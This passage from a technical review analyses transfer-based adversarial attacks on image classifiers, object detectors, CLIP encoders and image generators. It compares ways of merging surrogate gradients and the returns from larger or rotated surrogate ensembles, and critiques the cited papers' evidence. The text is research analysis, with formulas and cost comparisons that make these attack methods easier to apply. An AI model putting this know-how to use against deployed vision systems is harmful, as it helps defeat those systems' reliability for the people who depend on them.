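The gain with three objectives may be partly chance. The plain sum of three objectives succeeded 92% of the time in the projection test, but averaged only 77.5% in the paper's main results, where the standard deviation between runs was 28 points on one group of tasks. The paper gives no measure of spread for the projection test. The gain from 77% to 100% with five objectives is more convincing because its starting point is close to the 79.7% in the main results.

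Tae and Lee did not test whether projection improves transfer. They transferred only their single-objective perturbations between two versions of the robot model, and success fell from nearly 100% to 8.9% in one direction and 24.7% in the other.

### Aligning features instead of projecting gradients

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (March 2026) would rather choose losses whose gradients already agree than project conflicting gradients. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, they try to protect photographs of faces by adding a perturbation that disrupts several image generators at once. They argue that different kinds of generator have such different objectives that their pixel gradients are incompatible, so projecting those gradients may produce a poor compromise.

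Their method, ATFS, uses one target picture with a strong pattern, such as stripes, for all the models. It computes the target's features in each model's encoder and moves the photograph's features towards them:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \left\| \Phi_k(x') - \Phi_k(x_{target}) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is the encoder of model k. The attack minimises the sum of these losses, after rescaling each gradient to length 1. The models' feature spaces can differ in size, and the method never compares them directly. It assumes that moving towards the same picture requires similar pixel changes in every model.

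The researchers tested ATFS on Stable Diffusion paired with StarGAN, a generative adversarial network that edits faces, and on Stable Diffusion paired with VQ-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs images. The scores measure how closely a generator's output for a protected photograph resembles its output for the unprotected one, so lower is better.

| Model to disrupt | Attack designed for that model | Plain sum | PCGrad | ATFS |
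|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (first pair) | 0.639 | 0.681 | 0.656 | 0.512 |
| StarGAN | 0.546 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.523 |
| Stable Diffusion (second pair) | 0.618 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.522 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.818 | 0.744 |

PCGrad was slightly better than the plain sum in three rows and worse on VQ-VAE. It never matched the attack designed for a single model, which gives some support to the warning about poor compromises. ATFS had the best score in every row.

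ATFS's advantage may not come from aligned gradients. ATFS also beat the attacks designed for each model alone, which have no second gradient to conflict with, so at least part of the advantage must come from a more effective loss. It also rescales the gradients, whereas the paper describes the plain sum as a simple addition. Running ATFS on one model at a time would show how much the loss contributes, and applying PCGrad to the ATFS gradients would show whether any conflict remains.

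Zhang and colleagues say that the gradients of different generators are nearly orthogonal and therefore interfere destructively, but they report no cosine similarities to support this. Orthogonal gradients don't cancel, and PCGrad leaves them unchanged. PCGrad's scores differ from those of the plain sum, so some of the gradients probably did conflict. The average cosine similarity could still be near zero if other gradients agreed.

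According to the paper's conclusion, ATFS takes about 2 seconds per image and projection methods take more than 15. Projecting two gradients takes only a few operations per pixel, so it can explain little of the difference. The projection methods may be slower because their losses require passes through more of each generator.

ATFS used gradients from every model in the table, including VQ-VAE, so these scores measure progress on surrogates. The only test on a model outside the optimisation used DreamBooth, a method for teaching a diffusion model a particular person's face. For this test, the paper shows distorted pictures but gives no scores. DreamBooth usually starts from an existing diffusion model, so its encoder may have been the one ATFS had already attacked.

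### When does a repair help on an unseen model?

The earlier two-gradient example also shows how a repair can affect a target. Suppose a small step along a surrogate gradient that resembles the target's gradient raises the target's loss by 1. The table shows how much an equally long step raises that loss under each rule, depending on which surrogates resemble the target.

| Rule | Both equally | Only the first (long gradient) | Only the second (short gradient) |
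|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| PCGrad | 1.31 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Both rescaled to length 1 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MGDA | 1.31 | 0.30 | 1.02 |

If both surrogates resemble the target equally, every repair improves transfer, and simple rescaling improves it most. If only the first surrogate resembles the target, rescaling and MGDA make transfer worse, although they make much more balanced progress on the surrogates. PCGrad is the cautious choice here because it never does worse than the plain sum. The surrogates' gradients alone can't show which case applies. AdaEA and HEAT are designed to estimate this from transfer within the ensemble, but the estimate is useful only if the target resembles the surrogates.

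AdaEA, HEAT and NAMEA improve transfer to models outside the ensemble. Their main experiments all use the same four supervised classifiers as surrogates: ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small vision transformers. These experiments show that better merging helps across architectures, but they don't cover different training paradigms, modalities or tasks. TGGR tested two modalities on unseen models, but projection raised its success rate by only 4 points on one target.

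dSVA would be a suitable test case for contrastive and masked-image features. Its generator could be trained four times on the same DINO and MAE losses, using the plain sum, rescaled gradients, PCGrad and MGDA, with an equal number of updates. PCGrad's projection would act on the gradients with respect to the generator's weights, which is close to how Yu and colleagues meant it to be used. If rescaling produced attacks that transferred as well as PCGrad's, unequal gradient lengths would be enough to explain any gain over the plain sum.

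## When does another source of gradients stop helping?

An attacker can get more out of a fixed set of gradients by merging them better, or can add gradients from more models, more layers or more altered copies of the image. At some point the extra gradients stop being worth the computation. A useful measure for finding that point is *marginal gain*, the rise in the fooling rate on unseen models when one more source joins those already in use. The angle between gradients, which served earlier as an informal test of redundancy, doesn't locate it. Marginal gain depends on which sources the attacker already has, on the target, and on what else the attacker could have done with the same computation.

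### What the geometry predicts

Suppose n surrogate gradients all have length 1, each has cosine a with the target's gradient, and every pair of them has cosine c. The cosine between their sum and the target's gradient is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

If the surrogates' gradients are perpendicular, this grows with the square root of n, so doubling it takes four times as many models. If c is positive, it levels off at $a/\sqrt{c}$. At c = 0.1, four surrogates give 1.75a, twenty give 2.63a, and the limit is 3.16a. At c = 0.005, twenty give 4.27a and the limit is about 14a. Gradients that are almost perpendicular in pairs can therefore still become redundant as a group, but only when there are very many of them.

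The formula assumes that each new surrogate resembles the target as much as the earlier ones did. If an attacker adds the most useful models first, the gains will shrink sooner.

### From one surrogate to sixty-four

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured this on a large scale. They took 64 public image classifiers, drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 of them, and ran targeted attacks on seven other classifiers with a budget of 8/255. With T surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

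$$\text{success rate} = \alpha\log T + C$$

where α and C vary between experiments. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of points, so going from 32 to 64 models gains as much as going from one to two. The gain from a single extra model falls roughly as 1/T.

The fit is approximate, with reported mean squared errors that correspond to typical misses of 5 to 6 percentage points. Small ensembles gave very different results depending on which models they contained. The line must also flatten eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see a straight line, because with larger budgets the success rate soon reached its ceiling.

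They also prove a theorem about surrogates drawn independently from the same population as the targets. It implies that the gap between the attack's expected loss and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates. This levels off much faster than the fitted curve, because going from 32 to 64 surrogates would reduce the gap by only 1/32 as much as going from one to two. They warn that public models trained on ImageNet aren't independent draws and that the theorem doesn't directly explain the measurements.

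The logarithmic trend appeared only with attack algorithms that reduce the variance between surrogates' gradients or encourage them to align. With plain averaging and momentum, success still rose with T, but less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradient conflict because the average gradient became very short as T grew towards 30, but a short average doesn't show that conflict was the cause. Perpendicular gradients don't conflict, yet the average of 30 of them, each of length 1, has a length of only 0.18. Liu and colleagues also measured the gradients after ten attack steps, by which time some models may already have been fooled and have small gradients. And the momentum attack rescales each gradient and then keeps only the signs, so a short average doesn't make it take smaller steps.

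### Twenty surrogates for the price of four

No study seems to have been designed to retest the logarithmic curve. The closest is an experiment with up to 20 surrogates in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) separates the number of models used in each step from the number used over the whole attack. At each step, SEA draws four models at random from a pool of 20 and averages their logits. Over ten steps, it uses about 18 of the 20 models on average, while computing no more gradients than an attack that uses the same four throughout.

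Yang and colleagues combined each scheme with eight underlying attacks, at ε = 16. Averaging the success rates over those eight gives:

| Targets | Same four | Four of 20, redrawn each step | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 94.2 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Two vision transformers | 67.4 | 81.5 | 89.5 |
| Four defences | 84.0 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| All eight targets | 82.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
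| Relative computation | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Redrawing the models gained 8.5 of the 12.8 points that using all 20 at every step would gain. A likely reason is that the perturbation, and the momentum term if there is one, accumulate contributions from successive steps, so models that never appear in the same step still affect the same image.

All 20 surrogates are convolutional networks, yet enlarging the ensemble from four to 20 gained 22 points on the transformers and only 5 on the convolutional targets, which had little room left to improve. The larger ensemble removed 86% of the remaining failures on convolutional targets and 68% on transformers. Adding convolutional surrogates therefore still helped relatively more against convolutional targets, but the extra surrogates were far from redundant against transformers. The relevant comparison for an attacker considering a new architecture or paradigm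 is with adding another model of a familiar kind. The dSVA experiments lack this control.

The ceiling also makes extra surrogates look less useful when the underlying attack is strong. Increasing the number of surrogates from four to 20 raised the success rate by 20.6 points with plain momentum but only 4.7 with PGN, an attack that seeks flat regions of the loss. However, it eliminated 75% of the remaining failures with momentum and 66% with PGN.

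Comparing attacks by computation makes a stronger case for variety. The *variance tuning* attack refines each gradient using 20 random points near the current image. Counting one gradient per model and per point, the costs and average success rates are:

| Underlying attack | Surrogates | Gradients per image | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Same four | 40 | 72.6 |
| Momentum | Four of 20, redrawn | 40 | 88.4 |
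| Momentum | All 20 | 200 | 93.2 |
| Variance tuning | Same four | 840 | 85.9 |

Momentum with redrawn models did better than variance tuning on four fixed models, using about a twentieth of the compute. It also beat more elaborate ways of merging the four. SVRE, the variance-reducing attack, reached 79.8% with momentum, and AdaEA reached 73.8%, barely above the plain average. These results suggest that an attacker with access to many models gains more from redrawing them than from a better merging rule. The comparison counts only the compute used to run the attack, not the disk space needed to store 20 models.

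Extra gradients from one model can still help. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where ResNet-50 was the only surrogate, adding variance tuning to momentum raised the average success rate from 22.8% to 46.7% on four transformers and from 49.6% to 65.0% on three other convolutional networks. As with larger ensembles, the gain in percentage points was bigger on the transformers because their success rates started lower.

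Yang and colleagues report that success rises with the number of surrogates but flattens when there are many. The logarithmic curve fits this pattern only over part of its range. A logarithmic curve through the momentum attack's success rates of 72.6% with four models and 93.2% with 20 rises by 8.9 percentage points each time the number of models doubles, so it would reach 102% at 40 models, which is impossible.

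Their gradient measurements suggest that duplicate directions don't cause the flattening. The average cosine similarity between surrogates' gradients in the same step was 0.0062 with three models and 0.0055 with four. If similarity were this low across the whole pool, the formula above would predict substantial gains well beyond 20 models. The simpler explanation is that few images were left to fool, although the new models may also have resembled the targets less.

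In a smaller test on four defended targets, drawing three models from a pool of four succeeded 35.1% of the time, almost the same as using all four (35.2%) and better than three fixed models (30.8%). Yang and colleagues link rotation's advantage over fixed models to greater diversity between steps, because the cosine between successive combined gradients fell from 0.0023 to 0.0022. So small a change is weak evidence that diversity explains a gain of more than four points, especially since successive gradients were already almost perpendicular with three fixed models.

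### Choosing from a growing pool

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, apply rotation to CLIP models. Their attack makes one universal perturbation, which has to work on any image, and selects the encoders for each step instead of drawing them at random. It treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler must decide between slot machines with unknown payouts. Encoder i receives the score

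$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of its loss, $n_i$ is how often the attack has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. In the untargeted attack, the loss is the similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered images, so a high $R_i$ marks an encoder that the perturbation has not yet fooled. The second term favours encoders the attack has rarely tried. After 4,000 selections, an encoder chosen 250 times gets a bonus of 0.26 and one chosen 100 times gets 0.41. The attack then prefers the less-used encoder unless its average similarity is lower by more than 0.15.

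In the three main configurations, Huang and colleagues use 4, 8 or 16 encoders per step from pools of 16, 32 or 64, respectively. They report that transfer improves with pool size and that even one encoder per step can be enough. But the largest configuration needs about four times as many encoder gradients per step as the smallest, so comparing only these three can't separate the effect of a larger pool from that of more computation. A fair test would vary only the pool size, keeping the number of encoders per step and the number of steps fixed.

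Favouring encoders that are hard to fool could waste effort if they are unlike the target. MGDA carries the same risk because it favours short gradients. Huang and colleagues say that the sampling rule is not the main reason their attack works. This and SEA's success with random draws suggest that the variety of models is the important factor. However, all the encoders in X-Transfer's pool learned from images and captions, so it shows the value of adding models within one broad paradigm but doesn't test adding a second paradigm.

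### Is there a best amount of disagreement?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) would choose surrogates by the angles between their gradients. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* presents their framework, JMOF, for attacking object detectors. They argue that surrogates with closely aligned gradients add little diversity, that those with strongly divergent gradients conflict, and that an effective range lies between the two.

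Their selection rule doesn't use such a range. It starts with the pair of models whose gradients have the lowest average cosine, then repeatedly adds the model whose highest cosine with any chosen member is lowest. The rule sets no lower limit on the cosine, so it never rejects a model for being too different.

The ablation supports only the first half of the claim. A pair of closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred much worse than two pairs that were more varied. Results improved as the ensemble grew from two models to four, but a fifth added little. Liu and colleagues say this is because the first four already covered the fifth model's gradients. They report no ensemble that did worse because its members were too different, so the experiment can't show how much difference is too much. The pairs also differ in how well each member works as a surrogate on its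 own, which the angle between their gradients doesn't measure.

Liu and colleagues also found that the transformer-based detector Swin-T, used alone, transferred better to convolutional detectors than YOLOv3 did, although YOLOv3 is itself convolutional. They attribute this to Swin-T's gradients being more similar to those of the other convolutional models in the pool. If they are right, a surrogate should be similar to the target as well as different from the other surrogates. Selecting only for differences between surrogates can pick a model that is unlike any of the targets.

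The choice of targets may also make the method look more effective than it is. Liu and colleagues selected the surrogates from a pool of models and used the rest as targets. Selecting the most dissimilar models tends to leave targets that resemble a surrogate. For example, one target was Swin-S, a larger version of the surrogate Swin-T. Setting the targets aside before selecting the surrogates would avoid this.

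### Orthogonal gradient alignment

JMOF merges its surrogates' gradients by *orthogonal gradient alignment*, which makes them perpendicular and equally long before adding them. Put the gradients in the columns of a matrix G and form the Gram matrix $M = G^\top G$. Its eigenvectors, the columns of V, give combinations of the gradients that are perpendicular to one another, and its eigenvalues, on the diagonal of Σ, are the squared lengths of those combinations. The method multiplies G by

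$$B = \sqrt{\bar\lambda}\; V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue. The new gradients have the Gram matrix $B^\top M B = \bar\lambda I$, so every pair is perpendicular and every gradient has length $\sqrt{\bar\lambda}$.

For two gradients of length 1 with cosine similarity c, dividing the shared direction, $g_1 + g_2$, and the difference, $g_1 - g_2$, by the square roots of their eigenvalues, 1 + c and 1 − c, makes them equally long. When the surrogates nearly agree, say at c = 0.98, the shared direction shrinks to 0.71 times its length and the difference grows sevenfold. The difference may contain useful variety, but between two near-duplicates it could also be mostly noise.

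Suppose the attacker gives two such gradients weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is only 6% as long as the shared part in the plain weighted sum, but 60% as long after alignment. If the two gradients have the same length and equal weights, the difference cancels and the problem doesn't arise. But JMOF gives more weight to surrogates that are harder to fool.

Liu and colleagues say that strong conflict automatically shortens the combined step, so that the attack moves more cautiously. The algebra contradicts this. With equal weights of 1, the aligned sum is

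$$\frac{g_1+g_2}{\sqrt{1+c}}, \qquad \text{with length } \frac{\sqrt{2+2c}}{\sqrt{1+c}} = \sqrt{2}$$

for every c strictly between −1 and 1. The plain sum is the one that shortens. At c = −0.9, its length is 0.45, and alignment makes it more than three times as long. At exactly 1 or −1, one eigenvalue is zero and the formula breaks down.

The same holds for more gradients and unequal weights. The combined length is $\sqrt{\bar\lambda}$ times the length of the weight vector, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average squared length of the original gradients, so it doesn't depend on the angles between them. JMOF's weights add up to 1, so for two equally weighted gradients of length 1 the combined length is always 0.71, instead of the 1.41 that weights of 1 would give.

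Alignment doesn't guarantee progress on every loss either. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = −0.9, a unit step along the plain weighted sum changes the second loss by 0.83 in the wrong direction. Alignment reduces this to 0.31 but doesn't reverse it. With equal weights and gradient lengths, alignment leaves the direction of the sum unchanged, as PCGrad does.

Alignment can still change an attack that applies it separately to small patches, as JMOF does. Compared with a plain sum, it lengthens the updates in patches where the surrogates conflict and shortens them where the surrogates agree. In JMOF's ablation, aligning the whole area at once gave success rates of 71.0% on convolutional detectors and 73.7% on transformer-based ones. Using patches of 16 by 16 pixels raised these to 82.1% and 80.0%, while patches half as wide gave no further gain and took nearly three times as long. Much of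 the benefit may therefore come from balancing the size of the updates across patches. Rescaling the plain sum to a common length in each patch, without alignment, would test this.

### Redundancy inside one model

An attacker with a single surrogate can also try to remove duplicate gradients between the surrogate's channels. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in COGO, an attack on vision transformers. One part strengthens low and middle spatial frequencies in the image. The other samples random pairs of channels in the attention layers and measures the correlation and mutual information between their gradients. If either exceeds a threshold, the attack weakens one channel's gradient.

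The number of sampled pairs made almost no difference:

| Channel pairs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (%) | 57.90 | 57.94 | 57.93 | 57.87 | 57.99 | 57.96 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that a few dominant channels carry most of the useful information and that random pairs are likely to include them. But a layer of ViT-Base has 2,304 query, key and value channels in total, so if only a few matter, one random pair should usually miss them.

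Each threshold is a scaling factor times the average score of the sampled pairs. With only one pair, the average is that pair's own score, so any factor below 1 marks the pair as redundant unless its score is zero. Gao and colleagues tested values from 0.3 to 0.9. If those were the scaling factors, the one-pair version weakened a random channel without identifying redundancy.

In a separate ablation, the whole suppression component alone raised success on transformers from 46.6% to 62.4%. Adding it to the frequency component raised success from 72.6% to 78.0%, so the two components' gains partly overlap. For models with an extra token used in training, the suppression component also weakens that token's gradients, which could explain some of the improvement. Running the pair-count test with no pairs, and with randomly weakened channels, would show whether finding redundant channels matters.

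*SMP-Attack* (2025) varies how the copies of the image are altered. It builds on FIA, which blanks random pixels, and on a successor, RPA, which blanks square patches of several sizes. SMP-Attack blanks irregular regions that follow the image's colours and vary in both size and shape. In charts for two surrogates and three targets each, this did better than blanking single pixels, square patches of several sizes, or irregular regions varied only in size or only in shape. Because it beat the version with a fixed size setting and varied shapes, using several sizes did help there, though the charts give no exact figures for the gain.

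The added variety doesn't necessarily cost more. Without its other innovation, SMP-Attack took 5.15 seconds per image, compared with 6.11 for RPA and 2.74 for FIA. That other innovation is to attack an early layer for one step and a middle layer for the remaining nine, which raised the time to 11.25 seconds. Averaged over three surrogates, the success rates were:

| Targets | FIA | RPA | SMP-Attack, with staged layers |
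|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 78.2 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Vision transformers | 43.3 | 48.4 | 53.6 |

The last column combines the effects of varied regions and staged layers, so it can't give the marginal gain of either.

The staging experiments show more clearly an extra source doing harm. The single early-layer step followed by nine middle-layer steps beat both a joint sum of the two losses and alternation between them. Taking a second step on the early layer lowered success, as did taking one or two steps on a deep layer. The attack had ten steps, so each extra step on another layer left one fewer for the middle layer. *SMP-Attack* attributes the drop from deep layers to overfitting to the surrogate, but having fewer middle-layer steps may also contribute. In runs of 20 and 30 steps, five early-layer steps again did better than 15 or 25.
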